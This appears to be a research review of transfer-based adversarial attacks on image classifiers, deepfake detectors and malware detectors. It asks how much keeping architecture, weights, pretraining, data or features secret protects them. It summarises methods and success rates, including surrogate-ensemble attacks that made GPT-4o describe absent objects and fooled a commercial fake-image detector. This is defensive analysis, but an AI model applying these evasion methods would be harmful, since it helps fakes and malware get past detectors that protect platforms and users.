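In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Liu, Chen and colleagues built attacks using up to 64 surrogate models. They tested the attacks on seven models with different architectures from the surrogates, and counted a success only if the target chose one particular wrong class. Success rose with the logarithm of the number of surrogates, so going from 32 to 64 added about as much as going from one to two. With simple averaging, attacks using large groups stalled because the surrogates' gradients increasingly cancelled each other. Methods that favour directions the surrogates have in common avoided this. They also derived a theoretical rate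 of improvement for surrogates drawn at random from the same population as the target, but acknowledge that their experiments don't meet this condition, since all the models were trained on ImageNet.

Forcing one particular wrong answer is much harder than causing any error. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, built a standard attack on one convolutional network and found that it produced the chosen class in four others at most 0.31% of the time. Their own method succeeded 27% to 46% of the time on three of those four. A detector has only two verdicts, so someone trying to pass off a fake needs only to cause an error. When Liu and colleagues counted any error as a success, they had to cut the permitted change per colour value from 8 to 2 (out of 255), because the success rate would otherwise have easily reached 100%. That figure may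 overstate how well attacks work on detectors, because an ImageNet classifier chooses among a thousand classes, many of them similar, such as breeds of dog, while an attack on a detector has only one boundary to cross.

Liu and colleagues also attacked commercial models that answer questions about pictures. They used twelve public image encoders as surrogates and allowed changes of up to 16. In 52% to 99% of cases, depending on the object, they got OpenAI's GPT-4o to mention a chosen object that wasn't in the picture. With changes limited to 8, the range was 22% to 58%. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o. The test also didn't include an informed adversary, so we can't tell how much OpenAI's secrecy reduced the success rate. But the results do show that keeping a design private doesn't guarantee protection from attacks developed entirely on public models.

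*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on how far an attack can fall short of the most transferable one possible. The limit tightens when the adversary uses more surrogates, makes them less dependent on one another, or simplifies surrogates that overfit their training data. The main proof treats surrogates and target as models of the same general design, so it has little bearing on cases where their architectures differ.

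They also split an attack's average loss across models into the loss of the models' average prediction and the variance of their predictions, which they call diversity. They attacked a ResNet-18 using up to 18 small networks together as surrogates. Adding surrogates raised the success rate, but the variance contributed little. It was about a tenth of the loss in one set of tests, and in another set it fell to about a hundredth of the other term on CIFAR-10.

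Varied surrogates may still matter, because variance in the final predictions is an odd measure of variety. Suppose a model should output 1 and errs when its output is negative. Two models that output −0.5 and 0.5 have an average squared loss of 1.25, and one of them errs. Two models that both output −0.1 have a lower average loss, 1.21, but both err. The first pair is more diverse and scores better by this theory, even though the attack fools fewer of its models.

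The survey and benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) compares actual attacks and finds that those which create many variants of one surrogate model, for example by randomly switching off parts of it, tend to do worse than attacks on separate models. It attributes this mainly to the variants being too alike. The stronger methods adjust the weight given to each surrogate during the attack. This suggests that an adversary who doesn't know the target's architecture would do better to collect different models than to refine a single guess.

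### When the families differ

In recent studies, the largest obstacle to transferring an attack is the difference between convolutional networks and transformers. A convolutional network applies small filters across an image and builds larger patterns out of local ones. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and can combine information from distant patches starting in its first layer. The two may classify the same photographs correctly but respond to different details, and then their gradients have less in common.

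*NAT* (2025) describes an attack built on VGG16, an older convolutional network. A single attempt fooled 16 other convolutional networks an average of 84.0% of the time, compared with 53.6% for 18 hybrids of convolutional networks and transformers and 25.0% for seven transformers. The best rival method fooled the transformers 18.9% of the time. Poor alignment may not explain the whole gap between convolutional networks and transformers, since the transformers may also have been less sensitive to small changes.

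Ten attempts raised the success rate against transformers to 44.9%, and forty raised it to 53.5%. If each attempt had an independent 25% chance, at least one of ten would have succeeded 94% of the time. Some combinations of image and model evidently resist most of these attempts, and an adversary would also need some way to learn which attempt had worked.

How a network combines information across an image may matter more than which architecture family it belongs to. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) tests attacks on Mixer and ResMLP, two designs that combine information across patches but are neither convolutional networks nor transformers. Attacks built on transformer surrogates fooled them significantly more often than attacks built on convolutional ones. The paper suggests, without testing it separately, that this is due to differences in how the families extract information. If so,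 a detector with an unusual design may still be vulnerable to attacks built on a surrogate that processes images in a similar way.

The gap also depends on the attack. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) presents a method intended to work across both families and tests it with three convolutional surrogates and three transformers. The method came first or second among those compared for most pairs of surrogate and target, with large gains over earlier methods when the surrogate was convolutional and the target was a transformer. An owner who uses an older attack to measure how much protection an unfamiliar architecture gives is therefore likely to overestimate it.

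An adversary who doesn't know whether the target is a convolutional network or a transformer can also build the attack on both. *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2023) combines gradients from the two families and reduces the conflict between them. Hiding the target's family then makes the adversary do some extra computing and may weaken the attack, since a change that has to fool both families may be less effective against either than one designed for that family alone.

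## How much does a hidden architecture protect deepfake detectors?

Researchers began attacking deepfake detectors through surrogates in 2020. Carlini and Farid attacked a published ResNet-50 trained to recognize fakes from a generator called ProGAN. Without using the detector's weights or outputs, they trained a smaller network, a ResNet-18, on their own ProGAN images. They then altered fakes until this surrogate classified them as real, changing no colour value by more than 1 out of 255. The surrogate was a weaker detector than the target, with an AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.96, but the altered images cut the target's AUC to 0.22, which is worse than guessing.

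This adversary didn't have the target's exact architecture, but its surrogate and the target were both ResNets trained on ProGAN's output. The target was also very sensitive. Carlini and Farid found that a detector could be fooled by changes about a tenth as large as those needed to fool an ImageNet classifier, which makes even a poor surrogate useful. Their experiment shows that hiding the architecture wasn't enough to protect the detector, but it can't show how much hiding it helped, because they didn't try a second ResNet-50 as a surrogate.

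Gandhi and Jain trained two detectors, a VGG-16 and a ResNet-18, on the same collection of celebrity faces, then tested each on fakes altered using either itself or the other. They altered the fakes with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which is slow but strong. The VGG-16 caught 99.7% of unaltered fakes, 26.6% of those altered using the ResNet-18, and none of those altered using the VGG-16 itself. The ResNet-18 caught 4.6% of the fakes altered using the VGG-16 and none of those altered using itself. When the fakes were altered using the other detector, both the target's weights and its architecture were hidden. Some of the benefit presumably came from the hidden weights, so 26.6% and 4.6% are upper limits on what hiding the architecture contributed.

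### Face finders and other differences

In *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection* (2020), Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues studied four complete detectors from the top three entries in the DeepFake Detection Challenge, a public contest. They altered 100 fake and 100 genuine videos to fool each detector, then tested them on the other three. An ordinary attack succeeded in 38% of cases on average across the twelve pairs. Neekhara and colleagues attributed the failures to differences in face detection and preprocessing. Two detectors may crop and resize a face differently before passing it to the network, which can spoil a change designed for one crop.

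They then adapted the attack so that its changes would survive small shifts, resizing and noise. Average success rose to 61%. The adapted attack also altered the frames about 75% more on average, which may explain some of the gain. Still, when an owner relies on an unusual crop or image size for protection, an adversary can partly work around it without learning what it is.

The detectors' backbones also seem to matter in this experiment. Adapted attacks between the two EfficientNet-B7 detectors succeeded 89% and 99% of the time, even though different teams had built them with different face finders. Adapted attacks between the other two detectors, an Xception and an EfficientNet-B3, succeeded only 46% and 47.5% of the time, even though a single team had built both with the same face finder.

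However, that contrast has other possible explanations. The two EfficientNet-B7 detectors were better surrogates in general, and attacks made with them succeeded 62% to 76.5% of the time against the detectors that didn't share their backbone. Mamede and colleagues also point out that the four detectors differed in architecture, face extraction, preprocessing and training, so nobody can tell which difference blocked an attack.

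Neekhara and colleagues also made patterns that an adversary could add, unchanged, to every frame of any video. The best one, made on one of the EfficientNet-B7 detectors, worked against each of the other three detectors at least 75% of the time, although it was easier to see than changes designed for one frame. Someone who finds such a pattern online can apply it without knowing any detector's architecture or having expertise in machine learning.

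### The same attacks with and without the target

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas made a more systematic comparison in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*. They ran three attacks on five detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++, first using the target itself and then using each of the other four as a surrogate. The average success rate across the three attacks fell from 85.7% to 68.7% with a surrogate. The success rate of PGD, the strongest attack, fell only from 99.6% to 89.8%. The largest drop, from 85.8% to 59.9%, was for FPBA, which targets an image's frequencies as well as its pixels.

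The average loss of 17 percentage points again reflects both hidden weights and hidden architecture, so architecture alone accounts for at most 17 points in this experiment, and probably less. But the five designs weren't very different. In DeepfakeBench, whose training methods Serrano, Umlil and Thomas followed, four of the five use the Xception backbone and differ mainly in what they add to it. A more distinctive design might have lowered the attacks' success further.

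They also report "cross-dataset" results, but these don't measure the value of hiding training data, because surrogates and targets still had the same training data and only the attacked images came from a different dataset, Celeb-DF. On these images, attacks made on other models succeeded 55.8% of the time and attacks made on the target itself 53.0%. This is weak evidence that secrecy gave no protection, because the rates count every altered image that the target misjudged, including any it would have misjudged anyway, and the detectors were much weaker on Celeb-DF, with a clean AUC of 0.80 compared with 0.95 on FaceForensics++. Since attacks made on the target itself did no better, something other than the adversary's knowledge probably limited them.

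On familiar pictures, retraining the detectors protected them far more than secrecy did. After Serrano, Umlil and Thomas added images altered by all three attacks on all five models to the training data, the success rate of transferred attacks on FaceForensics++ fell from 68.7% to 6.2%. Retraining made no useful difference on Celeb-DF, where the attacks succeeded 57.0% of the time.

### Sixty detectors

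Mamede and colleagues trained sixty detectors, which make it possible to separate the effects of architecture, pretraining and training data that earlier studies had mixed. Three of the six backbones, Xception, ResNet34 and EfficientNet-B4, are convolutional networks. The other three, ViT-B/16, Swin-T and DeiT-S, are transformers. Each detector started from pretraining on either ImageNet or face recognition and was then trained on one of five sets of fakes: swapped faces, faces driven by another person's movements, wholly synthetic faces, edited faces, or all four kinds together.

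Mamede and colleagues used two attacks to alter 2,000 fakes against each of 60 detectors, then tested the altered images on the other 59, which gives 3,540 pairs of surrogate and target. AutoAttack, a standard set of methods, searches for changes that fool the surrogate. CW-EOT searches for changes that fool it by a safe margin, even after slight rotation, shifting, rescaling or added noise, much like the adapted attack of 2020. Both attacks fooled the surrogate more than 99% of the time on average, so an altered image that failed against another detector had usually fooled the surrogate.

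Surrogate-target pairs that share a backbone may also differ in other ways from pairs that don't, so Mamede and colleagues compared only pairs with the same combination of other characteristics. In one combination, for example, the surrogates had ImageNet pretraining and learned from swapped faces, while the targets had face-recognition pretraining and learned from edited faces. Some of these pairs share a backbone and the others don't, and the difference between their success rates is the effect of sharing a backbone in that combination. The table gives the average effect over all such combinations, along with the effects of the other characteristics, calculated the same way.

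| What surrogate and target share | Rise in success, AutoAttack (percentage points) | Rise in success, CW-EOT (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Family only (both convolutional or both transformers) | 3.73 | 7.12 |

Of these secrets, hiding the backbone clearly protects a detector most against AutoAttack, but it ranks third against CW-EOT, behind hiding the pretraining and the training data. Mamede and colleagues suggest that models with the same backbone may react alike to small changes in the input, while shared data may teach different backbones the same cues, but they didn't test this explanation.

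An adversary who has to rely on surrogates has good reason to prefer CW-EOT, which succeeded 12 points more often than AutoAttack on average. The lower figure, 13.48 points (95% confidence interval about 10 to 17), is therefore the better guide to how much hiding the backbone protects a detector. Owners would do well to be at least as careful with the pretraining source, which companies might mention in passing because it seems harmless.

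Mamede and colleagues trained each combination of backbone, pretraining and training data only once, so every surrogate that shared the target's backbone differed from it in pretraining, training data or both. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much an adversary would gain from learning the architecture if the pretraining and data already matched. That gain could be larger than the measured one, since two detectors that match in all three should be very alike, or smaller, since a surrogate with the right data and pretraining may do well even on the wrong backbone. Training each of the 60 detectors a second time would settle the question.

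### An average surrogate or the best one?

Across all pairs, AutoAttack succeeded 7.21% of the time and CW-EOT 19.52%. These figures alone understate the risk to a detector with secret weights. Mamede and colleagues found that, on average, 96.37% of the fakes caught by a target would get past it in at least one altered version.

These figures can both be right because different surrogates succeed with different fakes. Suppose an adversary uses each of four surrogates to alter the same four fakes, and each surrogate succeeds with just one fake, a different one each time. The average success rate is 25%, but every fake has a version that gets past the detector. In the experiment, each fake had 118 altered versions because two attacks were run on each of 59 surrogates.

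The averages apply to an adversary who picks a surrogate blindly and submits one version of each fake. They're the right figures for an owner whose adversaries get a single try, perhaps because a failed upload closes the account. The 96.37% applies to an adversary who has all the versions and knows which one will work. Knowing that requires some feedback from the target, so the figure is an upper limit for these surrogates and doesn't predict how well an adversary would do without feedback. It is more relevant to an owner who lets people retry freely.

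Even the most resistant of the 60 targets was vulnerable on 63% of the fakes it had caught. The result from the first detector an adversary tests can therefore be very misleading about how safe the target is.

To model an adversary with less suitable surrogates, Mamede and colleagues repeated the calculation without any surrogate that shared the target's backbone or whose training data included all the fakes the target was trained on. The share of fakes with at least one successful version fell from 96.37% to 64.48%.

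The whole drop of about 32 points can't be credited to the hidden architecture, because the calculation also hides the training data and leaves fewer surrogates. Most targets have 30 surrogates instead of 59, and those trained on all four kinds of fake have 40. Having fewer versions of each fake to choose from would lower the best result even if the missing surrogates were no better than the rest. A fairer test of the architecture would remove only the surrogates with the target's backbone and compare the result with removing the same number at random. Mamede and colleagues have released the results for every pair of detectors, along with the altered images, so other researchers could run this test without training anything.

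The 64.48% wasn't measured under complete secrecy either. The remaining surrogates could still share the target's pretraining, which was the most important factor under CW-EOT, and all 60 detectors were trained on the same genuine images. An adversary without those advantages would presumably do worse.

The drop also depends heavily on the attack. With AutoAttack alone, the share of fakes with a successful version fell from 91.90% to 29.71%. With CW-EOT alone, it fell from 90.01% to 62.59%. The two secrets stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise succeed with AutoAttack, but less than a third with CW-EOT, so an owner who tested only with AutoAttack would overestimate the protection against CW-EOT.

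All these figures also call for caution because many of the detectors weren't very good. Their average AUC was 75.3% on unaltered pictures that mixed all kinds of fake, and 62.6% on Celeb-DF. Most had trained on only one kind of fake, and they averaged 93.1% on that kind. But the attacks used equal numbers of all four kinds, so three quarters of the pictures were of a kind that a specialized detector hadn't trained on. When such a detector caught one of these, it may have done so only narrowly, which would make the fake easier to push past the threshold. A strong commercial detector might resist the attacks better. The ImageNet-pretrained detectors that had trained on all four kinds were closer to that standard, with AUCs of 86% to 96% on the mixed pictures from FaceForensics++.

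### Convolutional detectors and CLIP

The small effect of architecture family in these results is surprising, because attacks on general image classifiers that are built using convolutional networks often fail against transformers. Other studies of fake-image detectors do find that attacks transfer much less well between the two families. The transformers in those studies usually come from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

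In *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection*, De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues (2024) trained four convolutional detectors and four CLIP-based ones on the same images. Attacks designed for individual images always fooled the detector they were made on. When attacks made on one type of detector were used against the other type, they succeeded less than 46% of the time with lighter changes to the images and less than 64% of the time with stronger ones.

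De Rosa and colleagues looked for the reason in the changes that the attacks made to the images. Attacks on the convolutional detectors mostly altered fine detail, while attacks on the CLIP detectors altered coarser patterns. To check whether the detectors also relied on different levels of detail, the team filtered out more and more of the fine detail and measured performance. The CLIP detector could perform at its best without much of the detail that the convolutional one needed. So an attack on a convolutional surrogate may mostly alter features that a CLIP detector barely uses.

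Hiding the architecture protected some detectors more than others. Attacks could still make convolutional detectors pass fakes as genuine, which is the error that matters most here. Attacks from convolutional surrogates on CLIP detectors were better at making genuine pictures look fake, and did so only when the changes were large enough to damage the picture. A platform that wants to catch fakes would therefore benefit more from hiding a CLIP detector than a convolutional one, provided the adversary guesses the wrong family.

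Among the convolutional detectors, the backbone's name did not reliably predict whether attacks would transfer. Attacks made on any one of two ResNet50 detectors and a ConvNeXt easily fooled the other two. They did not transfer to another ResNet50, whose first layer, unlike those of the other three, reduces the resolution of the image. An adversary who correctly guessed that a detector used ResNet50 could therefore still have built a poor surrogate, even though a ConvNeXt surrogate could have worked well against some ResNet50 detectors. Hiding details like the first layer's design may protect a detector more than hiding the backbone's name.

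Architecture may not be the only reason attacks transfer poorly between CLIP and convolutional detectors. CLIP detectors are also pretrained differently, and Mamede and colleagues found that pretraining mattered more than architecture family under both attacks. Their transformers and convolutional networks had the same two pretraining sources, and sharing a family added only 4 to 7 points. Every transformer that De Rosa and colleagues tested came from CLIP or a close relative, so their results can't separate the effects of architecture and pretraining. An owner who kept a convolutional backbone but pretrained it on unusual data might get some of the same protection.

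### Surrogates from both families

As with general image classifiers, attackers can get past this barrier by combining surrogates from both families. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2024) found that standard attacks transferred poorly between architectures, but attacks built on several detectors at once transferred well.

Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, measured the same effect on seven detectors, three of them based on CLIP. They altered both genuine and fake pictures and recorded how far the AUC fell. With changes of up to 16 per colour value, pictures altered to attack any one of the CLIP detectors pushed the AUC of the other two to 0.20 or lower, but left two detectors based on ResNet-50 at 0.93 or higher. An owner who considered only one surrogate at a time could reasonably think that hiding the detector's architecture family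 was an excellent defence.

When Eddoubi and colleagues attacked six of the detectors together and tested the result on the seventh, the defence failed. Whichever detector they left out, its AUC fell to between 0.02 and 0.36. The AUCs of the two ResNet-50 detectors dropped from 0.99 to 0.13 and 0.26. Unlike the best-of-all result from the 60 detectors, this attack needs no feedback, because the adversary makes just one version of each picture.

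The changes were twice as large as those Mamede and colleagues used, and Eddoubi and colleagues don't claim that they're invisible. More importantly, most of the seven detectors were closely related to at least one of the other six. For example, one ResNet-50 detector is a modified version of the other, and both were trained on the same data in this experiment. The tests on nine detectors outside the group are more relevant to an owner whose design is really unfamiliar.

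| Detectors outside the group of seven | AUC before the attack | AUC after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Two built on DINOv2, one on a small vision transformer | 0.82 to 0.85 | 0.70 to 0.75 |
| CoDE | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| AIDE, Effort and DDD | 0.70 to 0.89 | 0.56 to 0.67 |
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.15 |

The three detectors in the first row lost 13% to 15% of their AUC. In a separate test, random noise of similar size lowered the AUC of the original seven by about 10% to 16% on average. The comparison is rough because the detectors differ, but it suggests that an attack built on the wrong surrogates may sometimes do little more damage than noise. The three detectors were trained on the same images as four of the surrogates, so their protection seems to have come from their unusual backbones or the pretraining that came with them.

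An owner can't count on a private architecture for protection. Other groups had trained DDA and OmniAID independently, and the attack still made both detectors score most fakes below genuine pictures. An owner can't easily tell before an attack whether a private design will behave like DINOv2 or like OmniAID, except by testing it against many kinds of surrogates. Eddoubi and colleagues warn that a good result on their pictures doesn't prove a detector robust, since an attack designed for that detector could still succeed. They also didn't attack the nine detectors through surrogates of the same design, so the table doesn't show how much more damage an adversary who knew the architecture would have done.

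### Detectors whose only secret is a choice

Some detectors measure how closely an image matches a copy made by an autoencoder, the part of an image generator that compresses a picture and rebuilds it. These detectors have no classifier to train. The autoencoder usually comes from one of a few public generators, so keeping it secret hides only which one the detector uses.

*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested how much that choice matters, using the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. An attack on any one of them remained effective against detectors that used the other two. When the attack targeted Stable Diffusion 3.5 or Flux, the detector with the matching autoencoder did worst, so a wrong guess did weaken the attack. Detectors with the Stable Diffusion 2 autoencoder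 tended to be the most robust, even when the attack targeted that autoencoder. An owner would therefore have gained more from choosing the most robust autoencoder than from hiding which one the detector used.

### Commercial detectors

Companies that sell detection services generally don't release their models, so they come closest to the platform that keeps everything private. Eddoubi and colleagues tested one such service, Sightengine, on a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that had briefly unsettled the stock market in 2023. Sightengine rated the picture fake with 70% confidence. After they altered the picture using a published research detector, one of the two based on ResNet-50, Sightengine rated it real with 91% confidence. They report that pictures altered using all seven of their detectors also got past commercial services.

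A single picture that starts at 70% is an easy case, and the attack might have failed against a more confident detector. The result does show that an adversary can sometimes defeat a private detector by practising on a public one. It doesn't show how much secrecy protected Sightengine's detector, because measuring that would require a second attack from a surrogate with the same architecture, which only the company knows. A company could run that test privately by training a second copy of its own detector, then comparing how well attacks made on the copy and attacks made on public models work against the original.

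## Do malware detectors gain more from hiding their features than their architecture?

An adversary who attacks a deepfake detector knows that it takes in pixels, even without knowing its backbone, whereas a malware author may not know what the detector measures at all. Many security companies rely on that. According to *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018), a commercial malware detector can have a publicly known architecture but combine familiar features, such as the system calls a program makes, with undisclosed ones, such as the file's reputation. If the hidden features provide most of the protection, the company could reveal the architecture with little loss of security.

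### Altering a file that still has to run

An adversary can slightly change every pixel of an image without visibly altering it, but changing a single byte of a program can stop it from working. In *MAB-MALWARE*, Song, Li and colleagues (2020) checked 253 malicious Windows files altered with an earlier research tool and found that only 93 still behaved as before. Of 225 files altered with their own tool, which avoids more of the ways to corrupt a file, 217 did. Attacks on malware detectors therefore mostly add material that the program never uses, rather than changing the parts it needs.

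Even when the file still runs, its features may not take the values the adversary wants. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate, an online service that classified PDF files using 202 features, including the file's size, the number of fonts and the length of the author's name. These features depend on one another. Lengthening the author's name makes the file larger, which shifts the relative position of everything in it. In one case the attack calculated a negative target for the file's size. Šrndić and Laskov had to make the nearest file they could, with no guarantee that it would be near enough.

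Li, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in their survey *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* that malware also has no standard set of features. An adversary's surrogate may therefore measure different things from the target. Take the linear detector from earlier, with weights (2, −1, 0.5, 1). An adversary who knew all four weights could lower its score by 0.45. One who doesn't know that the first measurement exists will leave it alone, and the score falls by 0.25. If the adversary's other changes happen to raise the first measurement by 0.1, as changes to a file can, the score falls by only 0.05. If the unknown measurement is instead the third, which has the smallest weight, the score still falls by 0.4. So a secret feature protects the detector most when it has a large weight and the adversary's other changes don't happen to move it in the direction that lowers the score.

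### Taking away one kind of knowledge at a time

Suciu and colleagues named their framework FAIL after four things that an adversary may have more or less of:

- features, meaning which of the detector's measurements the adversary knows;
- algorithm, which covers the kind of model, how its owner trained it and its weights;
- instances, meaning the training examples the adversary has;
- leverage, meaning which features the adversary can alter.

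The researchers tested evasion on handwritten digits, not malware. The target was a small convolutional network, and the attack repeatedly changed the pixels that most influenced the network's output until the network classified the image as a specific wrong digit. To hide features, they cropped a border from the adversary's images, then restored it before showing the altered digits to the target. To hide the algorithm, they gave the adversary a network with one layer fewer, or one with half as many neurons in some layers.

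The malware test used Drebin, a detector for Android apps, and a different kind of attack called poisoning. The adversary adds harmless-looking apps to the detector's training data so that it learns to classify one particular malicious app as safe. The table gives the share of attacks that worked on the target. Cells with several figures show results for different versions of the same restriction.

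| What the adversary lacked | Evasion, digit classifier | Poisoning, Drebin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 50% |
| Some of the features | 3%, 7% | 3%, 12% |
| The exact algorithm | 10%, 20% | 33%, 35% |
| The exact training data | 18% to 19% | 21% to 29% |
| Control over some features | 4%, 34%, 80% | 32% |

In both tests, the adversary's success fell more when it lacked features than when it lacked the algorithm or data. The adversary often didn't notice that its attacks had failed. With the image border hidden, 67% and 86% of the altered digits fooled the adversary's own model, but hardly any fooled the target.

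Suciu and colleagues concluded that secret features were the most promising way to protect a linear detector like Drebin, but they hid far more of the features than of the algorithm. When they hid Drebin's features, the adversary knew only 20% or 60% of them. When they supposedly hid the algorithm, the adversary still used a linear model, as Drebin does, and had only the training procedure or the settings wrong. A different kind of surrogate, such as a neural network, might have done worse and narrowed the gap between hiding the features and hiding the algorithm.

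The digit results are also hard to interpret. Digits in this collection sit in the middle of a mostly blank square, so the narrower border hid almost nothing about them. Success still fell to 7% or less, perhaps partly because the surrogate's smaller input made it a different network.

The drop in success rate from 80% to 10% or 20% combines the effects of hidden weights and hidden architecture, as in several of the deepfake experiments. The best available comparison is the adversary with the right architecture but not the exact training data, who succeeded 18% to 19% of the time. The surrogate with fewer neurons did about as well, and the one with a missing layer did 8 or 9 points worse. Most of the protection therefore seems to have come from the hidden weights.

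### When the adversary knows the features

Two studies of real malware detectors instead assume that the adversary knows all or most of the features, and vary what else the adversary knows.

PDFrate was a random forest, and its score was the percentage of decision trees that classified a file as malicious. Šrndić and Laskov started with 100 malicious PDFs, 97 of which scored 100%. They could reproduce 135 of PDFrate's features from published descriptions and alter 68 of them. In a mimicry attack, they made 30 versions of each malicious file by copying feature values from harmless files, then submitted the version that did best on their own model. In a gradient attack, they used a support vector machine as a surrogate, which finds the boundary with the widest gap between two classes and works quite differently from a random forest.

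Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Android HIV*, attacked Drebin and a second Android detector, MaMaDroid, which measures how often one type of call in a program leads to another. They tested MaMaDroid with four kinds of classifier, but their surrogate was always a small neural network, so the adversary never had the same kind of model as the target. One attack changed the most influential features step by step, like the attack on the digits, and the other was a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. In some tests the adversary could also submit altered apps to the target and stop when one passed.

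The table shows the results for PDFrate and for MaMaDroid's random forest. The columns use different measures, so a more successful attack has a lower score for PDFrate but a higher evasion rate for MaMaDroid.

| What the adversary had besides the features | PDFrate: median score after the attack | MaMaDroid: malicious apps that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 42% (mimicry), 34% (gradient) | 62% (stepwise), 56% (Carlini-Wagner) |
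| The kind of classifier | 37% (mimicry) | Not tested |
| The training data | 29% (gradient) | 80% (stepwise), 58% (Carlini-Wagner) |
| The kind of classifier and the training data | 28% (mimicry) | Not tested |
| The target's verdicts | Not tested | 72% (stepwise), 99% (Carlini-Wagner) |
| The training data and the target's verdicts | Not tested | 89% (stepwise), 99% (Carlini-Wagner) |

Knowing that PDFrate was a random forest helped adversaries little. For an adversary without the training data, it lowered the median score by 5 points. With the training data, the gradient attack on the wrong kind of model came within a point of the best result, although this compares two different attacks. The surrogate didn't have to be accurate either. A support vector machine trained on substitute files classified only 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly, but an attack built on it lowered the median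 score to 34%.

Knowing which classifier a detector uses probably helps an attacker more than the mimicry attack showed, because that attack used the local model only to choose among 30 finished files. An attack designed for random forests could have made more use of the information.

On MaMaDroid, the value of each secret depended on the attack. When the adversary had no verdicts, having the training data raised the stepwise attack's success by 15 to 21 percentage points across the four classifiers. It helped the Carlini-Wagner attack much less in most cases. But when MaMaDroid used a support vector machine, verdicts raised the Carlini-Wagner attack's success from 10% to 99%. An owner who saw only the 10% figure might think that hiding the classifier protected the detector, but that protection would disappear once the adversary could see which apps passed. Drebin followed the same pattern,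 with 60% of malicious apps passing when the adversary had only the features and 99% when it also had the training data and verdicts.

Neither study tested an adversary who knew none of the features. Šrndić and Laskov left that case for later work because they knew of no technique for it. However, they didn't know 67 of PDFrate's 202 features, and their attacks still worked. This is hard to reconcile with the digit test, in which hiding some of the pixels stopped nearly every attack.

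The most likely explanation is that PDFrate's features overlap. When Šrndić and Laskov rebuilt the detector using only the 135 published features, their copy gave files much the same scores as the real service. The 67 secret features evidently added little to the published ones, and changing the known features would often have changed the secret ones too. Keeping a third of a detector's features secret may not protect it any better if those features measure much the same things as the rest.

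### Kaspersky's tests of its own kind of model

Kaspersky, the antivirus company, compared an adversary who has the target model with one who has only surrogates of other designs. It built a neural network similar to the one in its products and trained it on about 300 million files. With the threshold set to allow one false alarm per 100,000 harmless files, the network caught about 60% of malware. An adversary with the full model could get about 89% of the detected files past it.

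For the second adversary, Kaspersky trained surrogates with different numbers and sizes of layers. They used the same features as the target but were trained on other files, labelled with verdicts from either the target or the full product. Attacks built on the surrogates worked about as well as attacks on the target itself, and sometimes better, but took more steps. Hiding the target's weights, training files and exact layers together therefore gave almost no protection.

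These surrogates were still similar to the target. They had fully connected layers, as it did, and some were trained on its labels to imitate it. A decision-tree surrogate might have worked less well. Kaspersky also chose which of its own models to test and how, but it had little reason to exaggerate that model's weakness.

Kaspersky also says that fooling the model wouldn't be enough to get malware past its products, which also use other models, detection rules and human analysts. This claim calls for more caution because Kaspersky did not report a test of it. A small experiment by Song and colleagues gives it some support. They altered 30 ransomware files to get past the checks that three commercial products make before a file runs. Two of the products blocked all 30 when the files ran. The third missed them all while offline, but its online version caught them.

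The adversary in Kaspersky's tests knew the features because in many products the user's computer calculates them and sends them to the company's servers. A company could protect secret features better by collecting the whole file and calculating the features itself. Kaspersky considered this the hardest case to attack but did not test it, noting that legal restrictions and network traffic make it impractical to collect every file.

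### Why did attacks transfer between different feature sets?

Li and colleagues reviewed the research on attacks against malware detectors and concluded that knowing the defender's feature set is critical to a successful transfer attack. They advise defenders to keep the feature set secret, for example by randomizing it.

A result from Song and colleagues seems to contradict this. They attacked EMBER, a decision-tree model that uses 2,350 measurements of each file, and MalConv, a neural network that reads the file's raw bytes. More than 80% of the altered files that got past one also got past the other, even though the two models share neither features nor architecture.

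The way the attackers altered the files probably explains much of this. The successful attacks on both models mostly added data, which changed the overall mix of bytes in the file. MalConv reads those bytes directly, and many of EMBER's measurements summarize them, so the same change affected both models. In the digit test, by contrast, the adversary's changes never reached the hidden border. A transfer attack depends on the target's features responding to the same changes as the surrogate's, which can happen even when the two feature sets look quite different.

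Shared training data may also have helped. EMBER refers to both a public collection of Windows files and the model trained on it. If MalConv was trained on the same collection, both models could have learned the same accidental differences between the harmless and malicious files in it.

A third possibility is that both models were easy to fool. When attacked directly, they let through 74% to 97% of the altered files. A change large enough to fool one weak detector will often fool another. The same tool got past three commercial antivirus engines only 32% to 48% of the time.

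However, weakness can't be the whole explanation. Fewer than 7% of altered files transferred between the two research models and the commercial engines, far below the success rate of direct attacks on those engines. The engines reacted to small details of a file's structure that had almost no effect on EMBER or MalConv. This fits the survey's advice, since the engines measured something the surrogates did not.

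The low transfer rate isn't clean evidence that hiding features protects a detector, because the engines also differed in their training data and thresholds, and one seemed to rely mainly on signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware. Song and colleagues' tool may also have lowered the rate. After each success, it removed every change the attack hadn't needed, leaving only those that fooled that one detector. An adversary hoping for transfer would keep changes that might fool others.

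The survey's conclusion therefore holds best when an adversary makes precise changes to chosen features and gets no feedback, and less well when the changes affect many features at once. Hiding features also doesn't protect against an adversary who can keep trying, since the tool that got past the commercial engines 32% to 48% of the time had no information about their features and relied only on their responses. These experiments are all at least about five years old, and commercial products have changed since, so the results are a better guide to which secrets matter than to how often an attack would succeed today.

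### Features the adversary cannot change

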